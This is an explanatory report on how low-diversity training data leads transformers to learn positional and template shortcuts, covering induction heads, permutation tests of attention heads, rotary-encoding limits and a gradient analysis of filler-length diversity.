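# How low-diversity training data leads models to learn positional and template shortcuts

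## Background: transformers, attention and shortcuts

A language model learns to predict text from examples. When the examples all look alike, the model can often reach the right answer from either the content of the text or its layout. Suppose a company trains a model on its invoices, which all print the amount due on the last line. The model could learn to find the amount by its label or to take whatever number is on the last line. Once the company adds a footer, only the first method still works.

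A *positional shortcut* is a rule that picks out the answer by its place in the sequence, and so fails when the layout changes. *Template cues* cause a related problem. They are recurring frames (a fixed sentence order, wording or grammatical pattern) that predict the answer without any use of its content. The research question is why training so often produces models that rely on layout, and how much variety in the training data it takes to change that.

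### From text to a prediction

Most work on this question concerns *transformers*, the neural-network design that most large language models still use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, that are set during training.

Before the formula is applied, software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the usual method, byte-pair encoding, with the string abcababc. The method replaces the most frequent neighbouring pair, ab, with a new symbol, d, which gives dcddc. It then replaces dc with e, which gives ede. On a large body of English, the same procedure produces a list on the order of ten thousand tokens, in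 which each of the most common words has its own entry.

Every token on the list has an *embedding*, a vector, or row of numbers (512 in the original transformer), learned in training along with the model's other parameters. The model uses the vectors for tokens 1 to T to compute a probability for each possible token at position T + 1. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again.

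Information passes from one token to another through *attention*. For each token the model computes three more vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by learned matrices: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Take the last token in a sequence. The model compares its query with the key of every token so far by means of a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) and divides the result by the square root of the number of entries. That gives each token a score, which is high where query and key match. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights:

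weight on token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the tokens so far

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If one token out of nine scores 5 and the others score 0, that token gets a weight of about 0.95 and each of the others gets less than 0.01. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so here it is almost equal to that token's value vector. This is how a transformer copies something from earlier in the text.

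One such unit, with its own matrices, is an attention *head*. The original transformer stacked six layers, each with eight heads running in parallel and a small network that processes each token separately. Heads in later layers therefore operate on vectors that earlier heads have changed.

The attention calculation does not depend on token order. If the earlier tokens are shuffled, each keeps its score, so the weighted sum stays the same. To encode order, Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position. They computed these *absolute position vectors* from sine and cosine waves, and found that learned ones did about equally well. Queries and keys then carry information about both a token's identity and its position. A head can match on either, which makes positional shortcuts possible.

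Most current models instead use *rotary* encoding, introduced in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It turns each query and key by a fixed angle for every step along the sequence, so position affects their dot product only through how many steps apart the two tokens are. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models with learned absolute vectors, and LLaMA, PaLM and Gemma among those with rotary encoding. It also lists a recent exception, Kimi K3, which puts no explicit position information into its queries and keys and gets order from a separate component in which the influence of earlier tokens decays.

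### Two rules for one sequence

A very small copying task is enough to show a content rule and a position rule coinciding. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, use sequences in which some token t appears with another token, o, right after it. Later t appears again, and the correct continuation is o:

… t o … t → o

The token t is the *trigger token*. The rest is random filler. Since o also changes at random from one sequence to the next, memorising which token usually follows t does not help. In the training sequences, the amount of filler before the first t always equals the amount between o and the second t.

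Here is such a sequence with real words, where t is "fox" and o is "lamp". The sequence below it is the same, except that the pair "fox lamp" has moved two places to the left.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | cup | river | door | fox | lamp | stone | bird | salt | fox | lamp |
| Pair moved | cup | fox | lamp | river | door | stone | bird | salt | fox | lamp |

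On the training sequence, the rules "copy what followed fox" and "copy the token halfway along" both give "lamp", because the sequence has nine tokens and "lamp" is number (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The two rules agree whenever there are equal numbers of filler tokens on each side. With ℓ filler tokens on each side, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger, which ends the sequence, is at position 2ℓ + 3, so the answer is always exactly halfway along. For example, with two filler tokens on each side instead of three, a sequence might be "moon desk fox rope fish wall fox", where the answer, "rope", is token 4 of 7.

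In the sequence with the moved pair, the task is the same and "copy what followed fox" still gives "lamp", but the halfway token is now "door". Copying the halfway token is a positional shortcut, while copying what followed "fox" is a *content-based rule*, which finds the answer by matching the tokens themselves, regardless of position. Kawata and colleagues prove a theorem about which of the two a simplified transformer learns, and the result depends largely on how much the filler lengths vary.

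### The induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the mechanism transformers use to carry out the content-based rule. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It depends on another head in an earlier layer.

In the "fox" sequence, a head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the token immediately before it and adds that token's identity to the current vector. The vector at position 5 then encodes both its own token, "lamp", and the previous token, "fox". In the later layer, the final "fox" at position 9 produces a query that matches any key encoding "preceded by fox". Only position 5 has such a key, so it receives nearly all the attention weight. The head copies the value from that position, which raises the probability of "lamp". If the pair "fox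 lamp" moves to positions 2 and 3, the key at position 3 encodes "preceded by fox" instead, and the head still finds "lamp".

(The helper head is itself positional, since it always attends one place back. That does no harm, because "lamp" comes right after "fox" wherever the pair stands.)

A head that follows the halfway rule would also put its weight on position 5, but it would do so because the query carries "position 9" and the matching key carries "position 5". The two heads have the same attention pattern and the same output on every nine-token training sequence, so telling them apart requires a test that changes the sequence or the model's internals.

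Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability. On ordinary text, such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". In attention-only models, these heads appear with two layers but not with one, as expected of a two-step mechanism.

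Larger models have induction heads too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all the induction heads in language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced prediction on a synthetic sequence task to chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably had another way to do part of the task. It is less clear how much of what large models learn from context depends on induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence on that point as correlational.

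### What training measures

Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. At each position in a training text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The *loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. *Gradient descent* computes whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many times on different batches of text.

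The loss depends only on the probability of the right token, not on how the model arrived at it. As long as the filler lengths match, a model that matches "fox" and a model that goes to the halfway position can both bring the loss close to zero. Which rule the model learns must therefore depend on something else, such as which one the early training steps strengthen more. The content-based rule also takes time to learn. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a modified transformer trained on a minimal copying task, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the sequence length.

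### What makes a rule a shortcut

Researchers usually test a trained model on examples it did not see in training. If those examples come from the same source as the training data and are constructed the same way, the test is *in-distribution*. An *out-of-distribution* test uses data that differ from the training data in some stated respect, here the position of the first "fox". The halfway rule gets every answer right on new in-distribution sequences but fails when the pair moves.

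Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution tests that the intended rule would pass. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model merely memorises its training examples and fails even in-distribution tests.

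Their own example is also positional. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when location no longer indicated the answer. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, and nothing in the pictures showed that the first was the intended one: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

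The same pictures would not have misled every network. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have used location in this way. They name four things that jointly decide which rule a network learns: its architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. A shortcut therefore depends on both the data, which leave open several rules that agree on the whole training set but disagree elsewhere, and the learner, whose construction determines which of those rules it learns. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people want from the model. The halfway rule, for example, would be fine if the first "fox" also stayed in place when the model was used.

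In the best-known early case in language, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. They suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occurred in the first. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. But "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" and does not imply it. BERT, a leading transformer of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary test. The paper also tested it on new sentence pairs where the overlap rule gave the wrong answer and guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 16% on these pairs. On two narrower versions, it scored 4% when the second sentence repeated an unbroken stretch of the first and 16% when it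 repeated a complete clause.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on that same training set and showed how loosely it constrained the outcome. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs where they had to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and no one could have predicted from the ordinary test scores which models would fail.

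## How to tell a positional rule from a content-based one

A positional rule and a content-based rule give the same answers on ordinary test data, so telling them apart requires an intervention that makes them disagree. For a single attention head, the obvious test is to shuffle the earlier tokens and check whether attention stays at the same positions or follows the tokens.

### The permutation test

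Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into two definitions in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. Suppose an attention head attends from the last token of a sequence to earlier tokens. Let xⱼ be the token at position j, and let s(x, j) be the head's score, before softmax, for token x at position j. Let π be any permutation of the earlier positions.

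- The head acts *positionally* on the sequence if s(x_π(j), j) = s(xⱼ, j) for every π and every earlier j. Each position keeps its score, whichever token stands there.
- The head acts *symbolically* on the sequence if s(xⱼ, π(j)) = s(xⱼ, j) for every π and every earlier j. Each token keeps its score, wherever it stands.

In the four-token sequence "cup fox lamp fox", the head attends from the final "fox" to the earlier tokens, and the permutation swaps the first two tokens. The table lists the scores of positions 1, 2 and 3 for three possible heads.

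| Head | "cup fox lamp" | "fox cup lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Symbolic | 0, 4, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first two heads behave identically on the original sequence. If the final "fox" itself scores 0, both put a weight of about 0.95 on position 2. After the swap, the positional head still attends to position 2, which now holds "cup", while the symbolic head attends to "fox" at position 1.

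The uniform head satisfies both definitions, because when all the scores are equal, moving them with the tokens gives the same list as leaving them in place. No other head satisfies both. If a head is symbolic, "cup" has the same score at position 1 as at position 2. If it is also positional, position 2 has the same score whether it holds "cup" or "fox". So "cup" at position 1 scores the same as "fox" at position 2, and the same argument applies to any other pair.

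Urrutia and colleagues proved that this also holds approximately. The variance of a head's scores is at most P + S, where P is the average squared change in a position's score when tokens trade places (zero for a positional head) and S is the average squared change in a token's score when it moves (zero for a symbolic head). For the positional head above, the variance of 0, 4, 0 is about 3.6, P is 0 and S is about 7.1. If P and S are both small, the head's scores must be nearly equal, so it attends about equally to every token.

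Real heads are rarely purely one or the other, so the paper defines two scores for how close a head comes to each. Both scores compare the attention weights on two positions before and after the blocks of input there are swapped. In the example, the weights on positions 1 and 2 start at about (0.02, 0.95). The *positional score* is the cosine similarity between the new pair of weights and the old one, which is 1 when the two pairs have the same proportions and near 0 when they put their weight in different positions. The *symbolic score* compares the new pair with the old one reversed. The positional head has positional and symbolic scores of 1 and 0.04, the symbolic head 0.04 and 1, and the uniform head 1 and 1. The final scores average over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between positions that differ a lot in attention.

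All of this describes how a head behaves on a particular input. The same head may act positionally on one prompt and symbolically on another, and a model contains many heads. In the language models that Urrutia and colleagues examined, early heads tended to be positional and late heads symbolic. To find out which rule a whole model follows, researchers also have to look at its answers.

### Template cues and the changes that expose them

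A model's answers can depend on a token's position or on a template cue, such as a fixed order of statements, fixed wording, or a fixed part-of-speech pattern (a sequence of word classes such as adverb, verb, noun). Testing for each of these requires a different change to the input.

| What never varies in training | Example | Change | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | "lamp" is always halfway along | Shift: add filler on one side | The model outputs the token that is now halfway along |
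| Order of statements | Biographies give birthplace, then university, then employer | Reorder the sentences | Asked for the university, the model gives whatever comes second |
| Wording | "X was born in Y" and no other phrasing | Paraphrase: "Y is X's birthplace" | The model no longer finds the birthplace |
| Part-of-speech pattern | Questions about countries always run adverb, verb, name, verb | Swap: keep the pattern, change the words | The model still names a country |

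In *Look at the First Sentence* (2020), question-answering models trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence did much worse on an ordinary test set. A fixed order can also affect what a model memorises. *Where is the answer?* (2024) reports that models recalled facts less well when they came in the middle or at the end of a training document, and that a smaller model relied more on the preceding sentences to memorise each one. Such a model may have learned to produce a document's third sentence after its second without learning the fact that the third sentence states.

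A reordering test must change only the position of the text, because the opening of a real document usually differs from the rest in content as well as position. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) tests models that search a collection of documents this way. It places the same passage at the beginning, middle or end of its document, surrounded by the same text, and calculates how much of the variation in search quality comes from the passage's position and how much from its type.

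Wording and grammar are harder to separate, since a paraphrase usually changes both. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) use a graded set of prompts in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" has new words in the same part-of-speech pattern as "Where is Paris located?", while "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" has the same meaning in a different pattern. A model that answers the first correctly but not the second depends more on the grammar than on the exact words. They also test prompts that keep the pattern but remove the meaning, such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which the answer "France" makes no sense.

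That last test has a loophole. A model might answer "France" simply because "Paris" is in the prompt. Shaib and colleagues therefore also put the same names into a pattern that training had paired with another subject, such as the genre of a book. If the model had merely memorised that Paris goes with France, the change of pattern should matter little. (Their results on fine-tuned models come later in the report.)

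These tests are fair only if the experimenter knows how each change affects the correct answer. Moving "fox lamp" two places to the left doesn't change the answer, but swapping "doctor" and "actor" in "The doctor paid the actor" can, because word order is part of the content in English.

### When the line is hard to draw

A fall in accuracy when a fact is moved is weak evidence for a positional rule. A model that answers correctly when the fact is at the start of a long prompt, but fails when it is in the middle, may still be looking for the fact by its content. *The Position Curse* (2026) makes this distinction about *Lost in the Middle*, a well-known study in which accuracy depended on the fact's position even though the task was to find it by content. Which wrong answer the model gives is better evidence. In the "fox" sequence with the moved pair, a model that copies the halfway token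 should output "door" every time, while a model that is merely worse at finding distant tokens should show no particular bias toward "door".

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, apply the same logic inside the model. They run it on two prompts, take an internal vector from the second run and insert it into the first. Suppose the prompts are these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
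- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

If the vector carries "second in the list", the first run should now output "jam". If it carries "Ann", the output should be "ale", and if it carries a direct pointer to the answer "pie", it should be "pie". In nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all three signals contributed. When the list had 20 groups of three linked items each, position dominated at the two ends. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behavior of one of the smaller models, and many of the remaining answers came from places near the one the vector indicated. A model may use both position and content, in proportions that change along the list, so it can be a mistake to ask which one it uses.

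Position can also be the right rule. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) includes three small tasks with the same format that differ in how much position matters:

- *Position only:* return the digit three places from the end of 3141592, which is 5.
- *Content only:* in a3b7c1, return the digit after b, which is 7.
- *Both:* in a3b7a9c1, return the digit after the later a, which is 9.

The first task is meant to teach a positional rule, so the rule isn't a shortcut there. Because the last two tasks differ only in whether the letter occurs twice, the extra positional requirement is the likely cause if a model does worse when the letter occurs twice.

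Urrutia and colleagues proved that, in a simple one-layer, single-head transformer, neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can solve a task of the last kind. When the two pairs with the letter a trade places, the correct answer changes, but a purely symbolic head's output does not. When the later a-pair trades places with an irrelevant pair further along, the answer stays the same, but a purely positional head still copies from the same place and so gets the wrong pair. A rotary head with two rotation speeds can solve the task because one part matches the letter and the other adds a small bonus for recency.

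An induction head poses a similar problem, since it usually has to copy from the most recent occurrence of a token. Its helper head is positional under the permutation definition. The induction head itself may count as symbolic, provided the test shuffles the vectors that reach it, each of which already encodes a token and the one before it, such as "lamp, preceded by fox". Shuffling the prompt's words individually would separate "fox" from "lamp" and destroy the pairing the head matches on, so the swaps should move whole units. In their tests on language models, Urrutia and colleagues exchanged complete statements such as "Alice likes the color Red".

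A model can contain a positional head, such as the previous-token head that an induction head relies on, without having learned a positional shortcut. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on which inputs we care about, so an out-of-distribution test is informative only if we specify those inputs, such as prompts with longer filler, reordered statements, or new phrasings.

### A task for each kind of head

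What happens if a model has to learn one rule or the other? Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, built two tasks with the same structure, one based on numbers and the other on letters. These are shortened examples:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number task | k | m | p | r | 3 | 1 | 2 | m |
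| Letter task | a4 | b7 | c2 | d5 | eb | fa | ge | b7 |

In the number task, the last token, 2, means "go back two places". That leads to the 3 at position 5, which means "go back three places" and leads to m. In the letter task, the last pair ends in e, which leads to the earlier pair that begins with e. That pair, eb, ends in b, which leads to b7. Both examples take two hops, from position 7 to 5 to 2.

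The real sequences had 17 tokens and required one to four hops. For each task, the researchers trained a 12-layer rotary transformer from scratch on 432,000 sequences. They gave it only one head per layer so they could trace each step to a particular head. They used the scores described above to follow the heads through training.

In both models, accuracy reached its maximum only once heads had become almost purely positional or purely symbolic. The letter model needed only symbolic heads, while the number model needed positional heads for the hops and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers.

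The number model works from the far end of the chain. In the example, one layer copies the m that the 3 at position 5 points to into position 5. In a later layer, the final 2 attends to position 5 and copies the m from there. Each further hop requires another positional head. These heads appeared one after another during training, so the model learned one-hop problems first, then two, three and four hops. The letter model learned all four at nearly the same time because they all depended on a symbolic head in the last layer, and that head was the last to form.

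The researchers balanced the answer's position across the data, so neither task had an easy alternative to the intended rule. The experiment therefore shows which heads each rule depends on and how they develop, but not which rule a model would learn if both worked.

### Why positional rules wear out with length

Next, the researchers lengthened the sequences by adding tokens in front of the part that contained the answer. The path from the last token to the answer stayed the same, and a model could ignore the added tokens. The letter model kept an accuracy above 90% on sequences of up to 850 tokens, while the number model could handle almost no extra length.

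Their explanation rests on the *discrepancy*, the largest gap a head can produce between its highest and second-highest scores on inputs of a given length. If the gap is very small, the head cannot reliably pick out one token. For example, a positional rotary head with a single rotation speed of θ radians per step gives a token t places from the target a score of cos(tθ). With θ = 0.8, the target scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.70, which is a comfortable gap. But because rotations repeat, some tokens further away score almost as high as the target. A token 8 places away scores 0.993, because 8 × 0.8 radians is close to a full turn, and a token 55 places away scores 0.9998.

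A slower rotation avoids the repeats but makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. At θ = 0.05 the first full turn takes about 126 steps, but the token next to the target scores 0.9988. No choice of θ avoids both problems. If we divide the circle into n equal arcs and mark the rotations after 0, 1, 2, … n steps, two of the n + 1 marks must share an arc. Some number of steps from 1 to n must therefore bring the rotation within 2π/n of its starting angle. The gap between the target's score and the next highest is then at most 2π²/n², or about 0.07 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. A head can enlarge a small gap by multiplying all its scores by a large factor, but a factor learned for 17 tokens may be far too small for 100.

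The letter head's task is easier because the eight letters can be placed evenly around the circle. Without rotation, the right letter then scores 1 and the nearest wrong one 0.71 at any distance. Rotary encoding shrinks this gap only slightly if the rotation is slow. At 0.0027 radians per step, a typical speed in one layer of the trained letter model, the bound on the gap is still 0.13 at 100 tokens. The trained models are consistent with this. The number model's main hopping heads used a speed of about 0.87 radians per step, while ten of the letter model's twelve heads stayed below 0.01.

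The theory's quantitative predictions are rough. At 0.0027 radians per step, the bound for the letter head falls to zero near 290 tokens, yet the trained model was still above 90% at 850 tokens. The construction uses one rotation speed, while each trained head had 64. Softmax also hurts both kinds of head on longer sequences, because it spreads attention over more tokens.

In *Your Context Is Not an Array*, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) studied transformers that decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They linked the models' failure on longer strings to difficulty in looking up a token by its index. The models performed better when they could find the token by its content instead.

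### The same tasks in large language models

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of both tasks to three commercial models, with instructions and worked examples in the prompt. They switched reasoning off and asked for the answer alone, so that the models could not count step by step in writing. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Length of list | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
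|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 96 | 55 | 87 | 40 | 92 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

GPT 5.4 provides the cleanest comparison because it did about equally well on both tasks at length 12. At length 32, its accuracy had fallen by more than half on the number task but had not fallen on the letter task. For the other two models, the selection procedure favoured the letter task, because a model had to score at least 85% on it at length 16 to be included, and there was no such requirement for the number task. Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro did not meet this requirement, so finding a token by content is not trivial for large models either.

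The comparison is also less controlled than the one with the small models. With a longer list, the model may have to count back 200 places instead of 10, whereas the letter task involves no counting at any length. And because the test measures only answers, it gives no direct evidence that positional heads caused the errors.

Some of the difficulty may come from the way transformers encode position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, trained models to find, for example, the letter three places to the left of z in a random string. Accuracy was 11% with rotary encoding, 10% with learned absolute vectors, 2% with sine and cosine waves, and 95% with a modified rotary encoding called PoPE.

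In ordinary rotary encoding, each pair of entries in the query and key adds a term of the form

a × b × cos(distance × θ + φ)

to the score. The sizes a and b depend on content, but so does the angle φ, which means that a change of token can shift the distance at which the head responds most strongly. PoPE removes the content from φ. It also helped on longer text: language models trained on 1,024 tokens at a time still predicted well at 10,240 with PoPE, while those with standard rotary encoding got much worse.

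## Why gradient descent favours position when training sequences are too alike

Urrutia and colleagues trained their small models on tasks that only one rule could solve. Two rules can solve the "fox" copying task, so it can show which one a model learns when either would work. Kawata and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a very small transformer. They found that training strengthens both rules at once, and that the variety of filler lengths in the data largely determines which ends up stronger.

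### The task and the model

As before, a training sequence has ℓ filler tokens on each side of the first trigger and its answer, so the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3. The vocabulary has N tokens, of which N_trg can be triggers. Answers and filler are drawn at random from the rest, so the filler never contains a trigger. The value of ℓ can vary between sequences, and each value has probability q_ℓ.

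To generalise out-of-distribution, a trained model must answer correctly for every combination of filler lengths that fits within the maximum sequence length, including unequal ones. The possible triggers are the same as in training, so only the positions can be new.

The model has a single attention layer, so it can't include the helper head that normally records the previous token for an induction head. Kawata and colleagues put this information in the embedding instead. Each token's vector has three parts, which encode its position, the token itself and the previous token. At position 5 of the "fox" sequence, the vector encodes "position 5", "lamp" and "preceded by fox".

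Without the third part, the model could not follow the content-based rule. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) proves a limit for a single-layer head that sees each earlier token on its own. The token after the first "fox" is random, so nothing marks it as the answer. At best, the head can rule out the first "fox" itself and guess among the remaining T − 2 tokens, which gives it a one-in-seven chance on a nine-token sequence.

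Training adjusts two matrices, and both are easy to read as tables:

- The *key-query matrix* has a row for each feature of an earlier token (such as "position 5" or "preceded by fox") and a column for each feature of the last token (such as "position 9" or "fox"). Each entry is the amount that this pair of features adds to the attention score.
- The *value matrix* turns the features of the tokens that receive attention into scores for the possible next tokens.

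Both matrices start at zero. Training consists of one gradient step on the value matrix followed by one very large step on the key-query matrix. Real training takes many thousands of smaller steps, but theorists often study the first few because they can calculate them exactly.

### The first step: copy something

Before training, every attention score is zero, so each of the T tokens gets a weight of 1/T. The model also gives each of the N tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/N of coming next.

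The first gradient step strengthens the connection between an output token and whatever is unusually common in the sequence when that token is the answer. When the answer is "lamp", the sequence always contains the word "lamp", so the step connects "lamp" in the sequence with "lamp" as the output. It does the same for every other possible answer. Positions and filler don't help predict the answer at this stage, because every nine-token sequence has positions 1 to 9 and the filler is random. After this step, the value matrix copies whatever the head attends to, but the head still attends equally to everything.

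Muşat and colleagues found a similar first stage in a two-layer model trained for longer. The output layer learned first. While attention was still spread over the whole sequence, the model reduced its loss by outputting an average of everything in the sequence, because the sequence contained the correct label.

### The second step: where to copy from

Once the value matrix copies attended tokens to the output, a higher attention score for position 5 makes "lamp" more likely. The second gradient step therefore raises the entries of the query-key matrix that link a feature of position 5 with a feature of the last token.

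In the "fox" sequence, position 5 has the features "position 5", "lamp" and "preceded by fox". The last token has the features "position 9", "fox" and "preceded by salt". That makes nine pairs. The words "lamp" and "salt" change at random from sequence to sequence, so any pair that involves them receives very little on average. Four pairs are left:

| | Last token is at position 9 | Last token is "fox" |
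|---|---|---|
| **Earlier token is at position 5** | From position 9, attend to position 5 | From "fox", attend to position 5 |
| **Earlier token is preceded by "fox"** | From position 9, attend to what followed "fox" | From "fox", attend to what followed "fox" |

The top left entry is the positional shortcut and the bottom right entry is the induction rule. The other two are mixtures of position and content. (Position 6 gets a similar boost, because its vector records "lamp" as the previous token.)

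If the training data have only one trigger and one filler length, all four entries grow by about the same amount, because each would have helped on every training sequence. The gradient contains no information about which entries would still work if "fox lamp" moved.

A sequence's influence on this step is proportional to 1/T, where T is its length, so short sequences have more influence than long ones. Attention starts out evenly spread, so each token in a long sequence has only a small weight, and changing its score has little effect on the output.

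### What variety does to each rule

Now suppose the filler length varies. In this model each position is a separate feature, so no single entry can represent "attend to the halfway point". The model needs one link from position 9 to position 5, another from 11 to 6, another from 13 to 7, and so on. Only nine-token sequences strengthen the first link, while every sequence whose trigger is "fox" strengthens the induction link for "fox", however long the sequence is.

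Variety in the triggers has the opposite effect. If "drum" is also a trigger, the "drum" sequences strengthen a separate induction link and do nothing for "fox". But nine-token sequences of both kinds strengthen the link from position 9 to position 5. If we leave out the mixed entries, the strengths after training are proportional to:

positional link for length ℓ: q_ℓ ÷ T(ℓ)

induction link for each trigger: (1 ÷ N_trg) × sum over all ℓ of q_ℓ ÷ T(ℓ)

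Here T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3 is the position of the second trigger. The table applies these formulas to the nine-token sequence in which "fox lamp" has moved two places to the left. The positional link favours position 5, which now holds "door", while the induction link favours "lamp" at position 3.

| Filler length in training | Triggers | Positional link, 9 to 5 | Induction link | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
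| Always 3 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.056 | Positional |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 2 | 0.019 | 0.038 | Induction |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 6 | 0.019 | 0.013 | Positional |

Between the first row and the second, the positional link loses five-sixths of its strength, because only one training sequence in six now has nine tokens. The induction link also weakens, but only because the sequences are longer on average. In the third row, the same induction strength is split among six triggers instead of two, and the positional link is again the stronger one. Including the mixed entries changes the numbers but not which link is stronger in any row.

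A modest lead in score is enough to decide the model's answer. The second gradient step is so large that it multiplies the scores by a huge factor, and softmax then gives nearly all the weight to the highest score. The weaker links are still in the matrix, but they hardly affect the output.

Kawata and colleagues trained the model on the data in the first two rows, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and plotted the key-query matrix. When ℓ was fixed at 3, the link from position 9 to position 5 stood out and the links between triggers were comparatively weak. When ℓ varied from 3 to 8, the positional strength was spread over several fainter links and the trigger links dominated.

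The formulas also imply that the model can fail on a sequence of familiar length with an unfamiliar layout, yet succeed on one of unfamiliar length. Training sequences always have an odd number of tokens up to the second trigger, so no positional link starts from position 10. With six triggers and filler lengths from 3 to 8, the model should fail when the pair moves within a nine-token sequence, because that length activates the shortcut, but succeed on a ten-token sequence with the pair in the same place.

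### The max-sum ratio

The induction link beats every positional link if the strongest positional link is less than 1/N_trg of their total. Since T(ℓ) is roughly proportional to ℓ, Kawata and colleagues replace it with ℓ and define the *max-sum ratio*:

R = max(q_ℓ ÷ ℓ) ÷ sum(q_ℓ ÷ ℓ)

The maximum and the sum run over all filler lengths in the training data. R is the most influential length's share of the total, after giving short sequences the extra weight they have in the gradient. A lower R means more diverse distances.

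For lengths 3 to 8, each with probability 1/6, the sixths cancel. The largest term is 1/3, and the sum 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 is about 1.22, so R is about 0.27. Other distributions give these values:

| Filler length in training | R |
|---|---|
| Always 3, or always 20 | 1 |
| 3 in 90% of sequences, otherwise 4 to 8 | 0.94 |
| 3 or 4, equally likely | 0.57 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 |
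| 20 to 25, equally likely | 0.19 |

The second and fourth rows have the same six lengths, but in the second row one length is so common that the others hardly matter. A dataset can contain many layouts and still count as uniform by this measure.

For a model trained on unlimited data with a large vocabulary, the main theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N_trg. If R is below the lower threshold, the model answers correctly wherever the pair appears. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on some sequences. The proof constructs one such sequence by filling both gaps with the same word and moving the pair well away from the halfway point, so that the model outputs the filler word.

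"Of order 1/N_trg" means that each threshold is some constant divided by N_trg, so twice as many triggers require a ratio about half as large. The theorem does not give the constants, so we can't use it to determine whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough for two triggers. The inequalities in the proof are too loose to settle this either. With two triggers, they guarantee success only for ratios of a few hundredths at most, and they guarantee a failure only with more than about 40 triggers. The formulas above suggest a constant near 1, but that is an estimate that leaves out the mixed entries.

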